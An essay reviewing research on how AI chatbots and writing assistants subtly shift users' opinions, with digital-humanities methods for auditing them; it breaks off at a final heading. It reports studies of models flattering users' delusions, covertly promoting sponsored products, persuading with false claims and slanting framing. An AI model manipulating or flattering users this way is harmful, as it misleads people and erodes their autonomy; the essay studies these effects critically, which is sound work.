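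Nobody could detect the tilt from one reply. If a tilted chatbot recommends the clinic 60% of the time and an even-handed one 50%, and an auditor starts out thinking the two are equally likely, a single recommendation of the clinic raises the probability of a tilt only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or 55%. Twenty replies are not much better, since an even-handed chatbot would recommend the clinic at least 12 times in a quarter of such tests. With 1,000 replies, the expected count is 600 for the tilted chatbot and 500 for the even-handed one. Chance typically moves the even-handed chatbot's count by about 16, the standard error (√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5)). A count of 600 is more than six standard errors above 500, and an even-handed chatbot would reach it by chance less than once in a billion tests.

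A researcher who could see the model's probabilities might find the 60% in a single case, but would also need to know that it should be 50%. The patient loses nothing, because both options are equally good for her. But if 100,000 people asked and followed the advice, 60,000 of them would go to clinics, rather than the 50,000 expected from an even split. A shift of that size on a political question could decide a close vote.

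### Suggested wording

Something similar happens when models edit what people write. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, told nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving each post's voice and meaning. They used classifiers to score how strongly each post supported or opposed its topic, and excluded edits that switched sides, since few users would publish those. The remaining edits still tended to shift posts in consistent directions. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, moved most posts about feminism towards support.

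A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict these shifts. The models tended to give favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but their edits shifted users' posts against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also calculated what might happen if people on a social network read one another's edited posts. In their mathematical model, each person repeatedly updates an opinion:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion of the people they follow.

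The number λ measures stubbornness. In the simplest version, an edit pulls each opinion x towards the software's neutral point ν:

edited opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 1 (invented values). The first edits turn 0.5 into 0.55, a shift that a writer could easily miss. Readers then move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.54, the software edits their next posts upwards again, and opinion settles at about 0.64. The total shift is nearly three times the shift from the first edit. If people are more stubborn, with λ at 0.5, opinion settles at only about 0.545, so the network amplifies the shift only when people are fairly open to influence. The example assumes that the software edits every post.

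In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant whose suggestions favoured one side affected both what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As participants wrote, an AI assistant suggested completions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards that side, and most of them were unaware of this. The suggestions had a stronger effect than static text, and warning people about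 the bias did not reduce the effect.

Explaining each suggestion would probably not help much either, because a suggested phrase is usually a reasonable way to finish the sentence. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), a suggestion may draw a writer's attention to one framing just as she is working out what to say. She then rewrites it in her own tone and adds her own experiences, so the argument ends up sounding like hers. The study doesn't strictly establish cause and effect, and its strongest implications concern assistants with a built-in opinion. Nobody deliberately biased the models that edited the social media posts, so ordinary writing software may have a much smaller effect on people's beliefs.

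Models can also make the opinions people express more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those without one. The researchers conclude that the essays failed to convey what the writers thought. But if people chose how heavily to rely on the model, those with no strong view may have been more willing to let it write, which could explain some of the difference.

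### Framing and omission

A reply can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side through what it emphasises or leaves out. The chatbot could correctly say that a trial found no benefit from surgery after ten years, but leave out that it found an advantage after one year. If the patient is the nurse who needs to be on her feet within the year, that omission might change her decision.

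*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of framing on 1,912 Americans. Participants read accurate summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments, then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

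| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to frame the events conservatively | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to frame the events liberally | 3.67 |

The default summary shifted readers' opinions by a tenth of a point compared with Wikipedia's, about half as much as the deliberately liberal summary did. The effect was small and was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately. The comparison also treats Wikipedia as neutral, although its editors choose what to emphasise too. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way, so someone who often asked it about history might meet the same slant repeatedly. It is not known whether the effects would add up.

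Users' own wording can also shift a model's answers. When *Framing the Narrative* (2026) swapped one politically loaded term for another in otherwise identical questions, all seven open-weight models shifted towards the position associated with the new term. A person who asks about a "death tax" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks about an "inheritance tax", and each may take the reply as independent confirmation of their own view.

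A model can change the framing of a text even when it only summarises it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models tested changed the framing of about 15% of the product reviews they summarised, for instance from neutral to positive. Those models are now old and were mostly small, so current ones may do better.

### Settling what a word means

The patient might ask for "the best treatment". That could mean the one that gets her back to work soonest, the one that leaves her with the least pain in ten years, or the one with the fewest risks. If the chatbot picks one meaning without telling her and answers confidently, it has made a choice that depends on her values.

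In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this problem ambiguity collapse. It occurs when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion people would normally have to decide between them. In one of their examples, a manager asks a model which applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with colleagues, but the model answers with a name, which the manager may take for an objective assessment.

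Their legal example is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. ChatGPT answered without qualification that the installation did count, and gave a tidy explanation, but it gave the opposite answer to other prompts. A judge who settles such a question has to give public reasons, which lawyers can criticise and a higher court can reject.

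Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions also settle ambiguous terms all the time, and that a model that listed every possible meaning would be tiresome to use. But they argue that models differ because one system answers huge numbers of people, users often treat its reply as final, and nobody can appeal. Their paper offers concepts and examples rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises or how much harm it does.

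Ambiguity collapse can be harder to detect than the tilt towards the clinic. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite work in which several models applied one of Anthropic's written principles, about humanity's benefit, and disagreed in 85% of the scenarios. That disagreement shows that the principle is open to interpretation. But if a chatbot always took "best" to mean the least pain in ten years, its replies would all agree, and an auditor who only counted recommendations would see no problem. To find it, the auditor would first have to think of the other meanings "best" could have.

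### Persuasion in conversation

A model can also be used to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

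Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. Later coaching against the model that had beaten them did not close the gap. When the model was limited to short messages at human speed, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed-down version, and across the groups the number of claims closely tracked the amount of persuasion.

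People could barely tell when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. All the arguments in this experiment were on the screen, so explaining any one message might reveal nothing the reader had missed. She would need to know how many of the 37 claims were false and which facts supporting the other side the model had left out.

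However, in a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people may want to discuss policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes outside an experiment.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes models persuasive, using 76,977 people and 707 issues. Models were more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence than when told to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the instruction to supply facts also made some models less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making more claims,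 because telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

These experiments assigned the model a side, whereas in ordinary use the model may go along with the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for potential disempowerment, where a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Most often the model had agreed too eagerly with the user's existing beliefs, such as that intelligence services were following them.

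Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships (about 8%) and health (about 5%). These figures mostly measure risk, not harm. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief or acted on one appeared in 0.048% of conversations, though people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Users also gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to others, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

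Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy. This method can reveal a model that confirms a delusion, because the evidence is in a single transcript. It would not reveal the chatbot that recommends the clinic 60% of the time, because each of those conversations would look harmless.

### When influence undermines autonomy

Everyone's opinions are influenced by other people, so the objection to these effects has to be more specific. In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer one based on manipulation, which they define as hidden influence on another person's decisions, typically by exploiting some weakness in how people decide. A persuader openly offers reasons that the other person can weigh. Coercion takes away acceptable options, but its victim knows what is happening. A manipulated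 person believes the decision is her own, although someone else has steered it in a way she doesn't see.

A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) fits this account. In the experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot told to promote them. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and people identified the promoted titles with 9.5% accuracy.

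Disclosure made less difference than the account might suggest. In another group, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", yet 55.5% chose one. People had been told about the influence in outline, but it was nearly as strong. Either disclosure turns manipulation into acceptable persuasion while barely weakening its effect, or manipulation is also wrong for reasons other than being hidden.

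Some people changed their minds about their book when they learned about the promotion. Before that, about a third preferred to keep their book rather than take a dollar. In the groups whose chatbot had actively promoted books, that share then fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those keeping their book. Most people may have endorsed their decision on reflection, but the result doesn't show that they would have chosen the same title without the sales talk, because they could only swap the book for a dollar, not for another book.

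The definition fits unintended influence less well. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, told Science News that chatbots' unnoticed influence on people's thinking is "the subtlest of manipulations". But if a model strengthens posts about feminism because of patterns in its training data, nobody has set out to steer the writers. They still publish opinions that differ from the ones they meant to express, without knowing it. An account based on what one party does to another can leave out this loss.

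Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, starts instead from what makes a judgement a person's own. Rhetoric changes people's views for some practical purpose, whether or not this helps them find the truth. Philosophical inquiry changes them by raising questions that people answer for themselves. For example, someone may believe that knowledge is justified true belief. A teacher asks whether a person who reads noon on a stopped watch, when it happens to be noon, knows the time. Most people decide that this person doesn't, and revise their definition. The new view is their own because they answered the teacher's question themselves.

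On this account, a judgement is secure if it would survive an appropriate range of further questions. Koralus calls this state "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. For example, a hungry person in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a delivery app, and would stand by that choice after thinking it over. But a banner showing the most popular dish makes them afraid of missing out, so they order that instead. The banner is true and visible, and they have the same options as before, but their new choice would not survive the question of why popularity should matter to them.

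The test explains what could be wrong with a labelled sales pitch. It also applies to accidental influence, since the writer of an edited post can ask whether she would have put it so strongly. It is harder to apply to the choice of questions. Koralus compares a good AI system to a philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the important questions without trying to win them over. But the tutor's opinion still guides which questions those are. A chatbot could ask the patient about travelling time in four conversations out of ten and about her exercise technique in the other six, reproducing the 60% tilt without recommending anything.

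Personalisation makes this steering harder to notice. Koralus points out that if one person sees a warning label on a sugary drink and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about.

### The case for persuasion by facts

Persuasion can also support autonomy. A false belief can keep a person from achieving her own aims, so correcting it with accurate evidence helps her to govern her life. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo then answered each person's evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

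That result is hard to dismiss as manipulation, because the model gave reasons and addressed the reasons people had given for their own views. Koralus cites it as an early sign that AI systems could change views on almost any subject while preserving autonomy. The later political experiments are consistent with it in one respect, since facts and evidence persuaded people better than the other techniques did.

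Yet Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. The conversational format therefore does not protect anyone, because a model can present false evidence as patiently as true evidence. The original conversations were good for the participants because the model's case was sound, but people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were very bad at judging whether a case was sound. Whether such persuasion serves autonomy then depends largely on the developers and whoever writes the model's instructions.

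Tsirtsis and colleagues used instructions published by X to test the platform's feature in which the chatbot Grok explains users' posts. On abortion, the context Grok added agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to a single guideline. They could do this because the instructions were public and they had compared Grok's treatment of many posts. A reader who saw one post with a reasonable note beneath it would have had no reason to look for such a difference.

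Accurate reasons would not remove the tilt towards the clinic either. Every patient could receive true reasons, question the chatbot further and stand by her decision afterwards, which would make the decision her own by Koralus's test. Out of every 1,000 patients, about 100 more would still attend a clinic than if the chatbot had been even-handed. It is hard to say that any one of them has lost her autonomy, since she cannot know whether she is among the 100 and has no reason to regret her choice. But the patients have lost something as a group, because a company has influenced how they divide between two treatments, and they could object only if someone read the chatbot's replies to many patients together.

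## What do digital-humanities methods add?

Digital-humanities scholars are well placed to read the replies to many patients as one collection. They study culture with computational methods, such as counting words across thousands of novels, and they study computation with humanities methods, such as interpretation and source criticism. At least one of them has argued that people who got used to demanding explanations would become better at judging for themselves.

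### A social right to explanation

Berry (2023), in *The Explainability Turn*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Digital infrastructure takes over part of the work of thinking. Google's search bar completes a query, and Gmail a sentence, before the writer has worked out what to ask or say. Berry is most concerned about the step in which a person joins separate facts into an explanation and so becomes able to decide.
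2. As software does more of this, people get worse at it, and companies can more easily nudge them towards whatever is profitable.
3. Meanwhile people have begun to demand explanations of automated decisions. The GDPR gave that demand some legal force, but it is also a social expectation that reaches further than the law.
4. Scholars and the public could use this expectation to question the systems they depend on, and in doing so rebuild the capacity to explain.

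Berry uses the term infrasomatization for combining software, data and automation into infrastructure that people think within, unlike a tool they pick up or an organ they are born with. His method is immanent critique, an approach from the Frankfurt School of philosophy that compares a system's claims and concepts with what it does in practice. For example, if a company advertises that its chatbot shows its reasoning, an immanent critic asks whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer.

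A social right would matter to the knee patient because she has no legal right to an explanation of the chatbot's advice. But Berry says little about who would owe her an explanation, or what should happen if nobody gave one.

Berry calls the discussion "largely speculative", and its second step is the most speculative. That step draws on the writer Nicholas Carr's sense that his mind was changing, the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's theory of the digital economy, and reports of manipulative design. Later trials found that people often do worse soon after they lose access to a model, which is a much narrower finding than a general decline in the ability to explain things.

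The argument also has an internal difficulty, which Berry points out. If infrastructure has weakened people's ability to connect facts, they may struggle to follow the explanations meant to help them, and may need visual aids, which would presumably be more software. The explanations can therefore help only if people still have some of that ability.

A more modest point holds even if nobody's mind has declined. Berry distinguishes an explanation as a product, meaning information that someone hands over, from the act of explaining. He observes that the law mostly requires the product. A company could satisfy such a law with a paragraph that the patient reads and forgets. She would practise joining facts together only if she had to work out for herself how her age, the scan and the way her knee moves bear on the choice.

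### Questioning the tool

Tool criticism means examining how a digital tool shapes its users' findings and habits. In *Unpacking tool criticism as practice, in practice*, van Es (2023) writes that the critic looks at a tool's data, workings, interface and built-in assumptions, and at how much the tool relies on the user's own training.

One of van Es's examples is Syuzhet, a program by Matt Jockers that charts the plot of a novel by scoring how positive or negative its sentences are. The raw scores fluctuate, so the program smooths them into a curve. Ben Schmidt, writing about a dispute between Jockers and Annie Swafford, pointed out that the default smoothing treats the start of a book as a continuation of its end. That may suit a sitcom episode, which tends to finish where it began, but most novels end somewhere different.

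A simplified version with invented numbers shows the distortion. Suppose the five chapters of a tragedy score 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and a program replaces each score with the average of that score and its neighbours. Chapter 1 has only one neighbour, so its average should be (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. If the program treats the book as a loop, the last chapter also counts as a neighbour, and the average becomes (−4 + 4 + 2) / 3, or about 0.7. The last chapter's average likewise rises from −3 to about −0.7. A story that falls from joy to misery now seems to begin and end in much the same mood, and a scholar who saw only the curve could base a theory on it.

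Mathieu Jacomy, who helped develop the network-drawing program Gephi, objects that critics imagine too much intention behind such features. He says most toolmakers are experimenting and don't want to influence anybody. Van Es accepts that many features are accidents but replies that they affect the results anyway. Those effects are what matter to a user. A chatbot's tendency to give one answer where a doctor would ask a question first affects users even if nobody planned it.

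In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025), two researchers at the University of Bergen, report that their journal ran their manuscript through an AI editing tool, Paperpal Preflight, and asked them to check "a light text edit" that contained hundreds of small changes. The tool had altered the wording of direct quotations, renamed the scholar Rafael Pérez y Pérez "Rafael Pérez and Pérez", and changed "demonym", the word for a name such as "Norwegian", to "denomination". They caught the errors because they knew what they had written, but a patient can't check a chatbot's summary of a trial this way if she has never read the trial.

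### Following a word through the code

Scholars in critical code studies closely read source code, along with its comments and documentation, as a text that people wrote for reasons. In *Tracing Toxicity Through Code* (2023), Berry applies this method to software from Google and its unit Jigsaw that compares two models for detecting toxic comments. Berry follows the word "toxic" down through the layers of the program.

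In the top layer, toxicity is a column called "is_toxic" that contains a 0 or a 1, with no definition. A note in a related file describes it as the percentage of raters who labelled a comment toxic. The documentation for another layer defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The bottom layer is the raters, three to ten for each comment. If six out of ten call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6.

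A model trained on those labels therefore predicts how many people would object to a comment rather than how bad the comment is. A mild insult that everyone recognises could score higher than a veiled threat that half the raters miss. With so few raters, the labels are also rough. If 60% of all readers would call a comment toxic, three randomly chosen raters will all call it toxic about 22% of the time (0.6³), and none of them will about 6% (0.4³). Berry found no record in the dataset of how many people had rated each comment.

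The software also had a serious bias. One version gave "I am a man" a toxicity score of 20% and "I am a gay black woman" 87%. Jigsaw explained that the names of frequently targeted groups appeared mostly in abusive comments in the training data, so the model had learned to treat the names as a sign of toxicity. People discovered this by typing in sentences and comparing the scores. Berry's reading of the code explains what the scores mean, but it could not show that "gay" raises them, because that association was stored in the model's weights and not in the code.

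The main objection to applying critical code studies to chatbots is that a language model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, whereas code has named variables, comments and programmers whose purposes a reader can try to recover. Bernhard Rieder, whom van Es cites, doubts that humanities scholars can read even ordinary code with enough awareness of its context. Van Es answers, following Schmidt, that scholars need to understand what a program does to its material and whether this suits their purpose, which takes less expertise than reading every line. Schmidt's criticism of Syuzhet is a good example of this approach.

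However, much of the text around the weights is still readable, including system prompts and companies' instructions to raters. The researchers who traced a slant in Grok's notes on abortion to a single published guideline were doing something close to critical code studies. Similar work on medical advice would examine what a company told its raters to prefer when a patient asks about surgery, but that depends on the company publishing its instructions.

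### Ways into a model without readable code

Some philosophers conclude that neural networks are beyond human understanding. *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks* (Dobson, 2023) argues that giving up on understanding them leaves the discussion to people who make exaggerated claims about the networks' knowledge. This gives a reason to try without showing that the attempt will succeed, but Dobson also sets out seven strategies for reading Transformer models.

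| Strategy | What the critic does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine training data | Reads samples and labels, as Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen did with the image collection ImageNet | The data |
| Prompt the model | Studies what it produces in reply to chosen prompts | A chat window |
| Test it adversarially | Submits borderline or misleading cases and studies the mistakes | A chat window, or a way to submit many inputs |
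| Study its components | Compares how it represents a word in different contexts | The weights |
| Visualise its features | Draws maps of which words its attention modules connect | The internal activity |
| Use another model | Trains a simpler, readable model to imitate its decisions | Many of its outputs |
| Add programming hooks | Records what changes inside as it trains or runs | A copy that the critic can run |

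Prompting can reveal a system's hidden instructions to researchers who cannot see its code. Fabian Offert and Thao Phan gave OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "A sign that spells". From the resulting pictures, they concluded that OpenAI's attempt to reduce bias amounted to little more than adding words about diversity to users' prompts.

An outsider could study the knee chatbot by collecting several thousand patients' messages and its replies, then training a simpler program that only counts words to predict which messages lead to a recommendation of surgery. The words this program weights most heavily, perhaps "locked" or "athlete", would be clues about the chatbot but not proof, because the simpler program might reach the same predictions in a different way. Dobson accepts this limit and says such a program can't explain the original model's behaviour.

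The strategies that require weights have become outdated faster. Dobson relies largely on small open models such as GPT-2, and computer scientists have since developed much more detailed attribution methods. Dobson's distinction between explaining and interpreting is a more lasting contribution. An explanation describes how a system reached a result, while an interpretation considers what the ambiguities in its operation could mean. A diagram of every step that led to "physiotherapy" would not settle whether the chatbot treats the patient's job as a medical fact or as a matter for her to weigh.

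Historians of science have tried using explainability methods to find out what makes an early modern drawing a picture of a mathematical instrument. *Explainability and transparency in the realm of digital humanities* (El-Hajj, Eberle and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on pages from old astronomy textbooks, with heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each classification. The network classifies images, but the same approach can be applied to language models.

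Their first network had to separate pages with instruments from pages without any illustration. It succeeded, but its heatmaps didn't help the historians, because it had only learned to detect whether a page had a picture. El-Hajj and colleagues then added 1,870 scientific diagrams and 352 drawings of machines, for a total of 5,879 pages in four classes, so that a new network would have to learn what distinguishes an instrument from other drawings. The new network classified 96% of the test pages correctly, although it performed worst on instruments.

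The historians could have received perfectly faithful explanations from the first network and still learned nothing about instruments. An explanation depends on what the researcher is comparing. A study of why the chatbot recommends physiotherapy rather than nothing might find only that the patient is in pain. To find out why it recommends physiotherapy rather than surgery, the researcher would need to compare those replies with ones that recommend surgery.

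### Reading many outputs

Literary scholars call the careful study of a short passage close reading, and the search for patterns across more texts than anyone could read distant reading. A researcher can combine them to study a chatbot:

1. Fix a question, such as "When patients ask for the best treatment for a torn meniscus, what does the chatbot take 'best' to mean?"
2. Vary the prompt, one thing at a time. The patient might be a roofer in one version and a retired teacher in another. At least one change should be trivial, such as an added full stop.
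3. Collect many outputs, say 100 for each version, each in a new chat.
4. Count patterns across them.
5. Read a sample closely.
6. Record the model's exact version, the date, the settings and every prompt.

*LLMbench* (Berry 2026) presents a free program for comparing outputs and tries it with a question about an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the question five times, and Berry then altered the wording slightly. This trivial change shows how much of the variation between replies is meaningless. The table shows how many words the replies had in common.

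| Replies compared | Overlap in words |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, five runs (average) | 42.4% |
| Original and "step by step" added | 41% |
| Original and rephrased as a question | 38% |
| Original and "please" added | 35% |
| Original and full stop added | 33% |

Replies to the identical prompt differ in more than half of their words, so the full stop accounts for at most nine percentage points of the two-thirds difference in the last row. Each altered prompt has only one reply, so the full stop may have had no effect.

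Counting and close reading also correct each other. In an invented example, a researcher reads thirty of the replies about the knee and notices that the chatbot tends to compare treatments for the roofer by how soon he could work, and for the teacher by how much pain she would have. Nobody would have counted this without first reading the replies. The researcher then checks the impression on new replies, since the first thirty are certain to show a pattern that was found in them. If 71 of 100 new replies to the roofer put work first, and 38 of 100 to the teacher do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. An auditor can't count how often the chatbot chooses one meaning of "best" without having thought of the other meanings, and reading the replies first helps somewhat with this.

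Berry's program also lets a close reader see words the model might have written instead. At the 26th token of one reply, Gemini wrote "concerning", which had a probability of 11.76%, slightly lower than "the", "through" or "in". Berry argues that "the" would have led to a different sentence structure. At the same position in its own reply, GPT-4o effectively had two options, "and" at 49% and a full stop at 37%.

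The program summarises this uncertainty as entropy, measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of one bit, and a choice between four has two. Berry reports 2.315 bits for Gemini's 26th token. The five listed words produce that figure only if their probabilities are first rescaled to add up to 100%, which leaves out the 35% that Gemini assigned to all other words. Five words can never produce more than 2.32 bits, however uncertain the model is. With the missing words included, the entropy must be at least about 3 bits. A scholar who used the program to compare two models would therefore underestimate the uncertainty of the more uncertain one, the kind of error that tool criticism is meant to catch.

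#### Eleven thousand stories

Rettberg and Wigers followed nearly the whole procedure when they studied whether a model trained largely on American texts could write stories that suit other countries. Between 13 and 19 January 2025 they sent OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", and did the same for 235 other nationalities. They collected 50 stories for each, or 11,800 in all, and later added 50 with no nationality specified.

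The stories come to nearly 20 million words, so the analysis began with counting. The most frequent word was "heart". Of the 50 American stories, 23 had titles that began "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories were called "The Whispering Pines". A sample of 50 is large enough to show patterns this strong, but not small differences between countries, because the 46% share of "The Last Train" titles has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

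Rettberg and Wigers then read all the stories from a few countries and samples from many others, and found much the same plot nearly everywhere. Someone lives in or returns to a small town or village that is losing its traditions, and revives it by organising a festival or another community event. The details vary by country, with fjords in Norway and olive trees in Palestine, but there is hardly any romance, and a festival can solve most conflicts. They remark that a single story seems to be about a particular person in a particular situation, but that this impression disappears when one reads many together.

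Close reading also found differences that word counts can't show. A count can show that olive trees are common in the Israeli stories and even more common in the Palestinian ones, but not whom the characters are up against. In one Palestinian story an army patrol interrupts the harvest, whereas in two of the Israeli ones a developer who wants to build hotels threatens the olive grove.

The study is limited to one small, now old model and one basic prompt. Rettberg and Wigers say that human stories are far more diverse, but they did not run the same analysis on a collection of them. Their closest comparison is a *New York Times* count of 424 Hallmark films, an American genre famous for its uniformity, in which 40% of the heroines return to their home town. The paper also wrongly places gpt-4o-mini in OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, so its remarks on how the company trained the model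 are unreliable. Because the researchers recorded the model's exact name, readers can spot the mistake and still use the stories.

The researchers also used AI for some of the analysis. *Implementing Generative AI in the Historical Studies* (2025) distinguishes AI as a supplementary tool from AI as part of the method, and this study has examples of both. ChatGPT suggested charts, which the researchers then checked and programmed themselves. But gpt-4o-mini, the model under study, also wrote a 50-word summary of every story. Another program, which was trained on tweets and had no category for neutral text, then rated the emotion in those summaries. Any finding about the stories' mood would therefore depend on how gpt-4o-mini summarised its own stories.

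#### Where a pattern comes from

Rettberg and Wigers leave open whether their prompt caused the similarity. The word "potential" in the prompt had a surprising influence. Without it, the model summarised existing novels in early tests, and in later tests it wrote mostly in each country's language.

In *Evaluating bias within an epistemological framework for AI-based research in the humanities*, Oberbichler and Petz (2025) suggest looking for bias in three places: the sources and data, the model or tool, and the prompt and output. They are historians who use language models to analyse documents, and their two projects show why it helps to consider the three places separately.

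One project studies Austrian court records from 1933 to 1938, in which officials described defendants in biased terms, such as calling them morally corrupt or labelling them as Jewish or Socialist. The historians are studying this bias, but a model trained to avoid offensive language might tone it down. It might also repeat the officials' labels as if they were facts. Someone who read only the model's output would not see either error.

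The other project looks for articles about the 1908 Messina earthquake in old newspapers in several languages. Oberbichler and Petz propose comparing the model's selection with one made by people, separately for each language. If the model misses more of the Italian articles than the English ones, researchers can try an Italian prompt. If that closes the gap, the prompt was at least partly the cause. If not, the model may have been trained on too little historical Italian. Oberbichler and Petz also add a form on which researchers record the model, the prompts and their decisions. The framework organises checks that careful researchers might make anyway, and nobody has yet tested whether people who use it make fewer mistakes.

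Varying both the prompt and the model gives firmer results. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. One prompt asked for an improved version, another only for a rewrite, and a third told the model to preserve the writer's voice. All three models shifted the style in the same direction, whether the prompt said "improve" or "rewrite". Asking them to preserve the voice made the shift 32% smaller but did not reverse it.

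Two of the changes bear on Berry's worry about explanation. The rewritten stories were more distant from the events and replaced explicit reasoning about causes with compressed, abstract statements. Suppose the patient asks a chatbot to tidy up a note for her doctor that says "it hurts because I kneel all day at work, and it got worse when I changed jobs". If the chatbot changes this to "persistent work-related discomfort", the note loses the connections she had made herself, which could have helped her doctor. But the study measured texts, and it doesn't show that the writers became less able to explain their own lives.

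### Can anyone repeat a reading?

A measurement is of little use if other people can't repeat it. Readings of chatbots are hard to repeat, partly because companies update commercial models without publishing everything they have changed, sometimes keeping the same name. Berry therefore describes a saved comparison as a historical snapshot, which others can examine later but can't rerun under the same conditions. Researchers can partly solve this by publishing the outputs. Rettberg and Wigers put all their stories and code online, so anyone who doubts their finding about the festival plot can check the stories for exceptions.

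The second reason is that readers differ. Berry acknowledges that readings made with the program are interpretations, not measurements. High entropy at a word shows that the model had several options, but the reader must decide whether the choice changed the direction of the argument or was merely between synonyms.

In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) sensibly argue that how a researcher gets an idea need not be reproducible, but some later steps must be. The person who first noticed that the roofer and the teacher got different answers may have had a lucky hunch, but another reader using the same written definitions should sort the replies into "work first" and "pain first" in much the same way.

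To test whether readers apply the categories consistently, suppose two people sort the same 100 replies and agree on 84. If each puts 80 in "pain first" and 20 in the other category, they would be expected to agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance alone. A common statistic called kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate, which is a good reason to sharpen the definitions before publishing any counts.

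Using a language model as the second reader would be quicker. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh warn that models are weakest when a task depends on context or hidden meaning, and that they tend to give confident answers even then. They recommend treating a model like a capable second-year student by giving it a small task with clear rules and examples, making it quote the passages it relies on, and leaving the difficult decisions to a person. The quotations matter most here because they let someone else see why the model put a reply in one pile and not the other.

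### Does it improve anyone's judgement?

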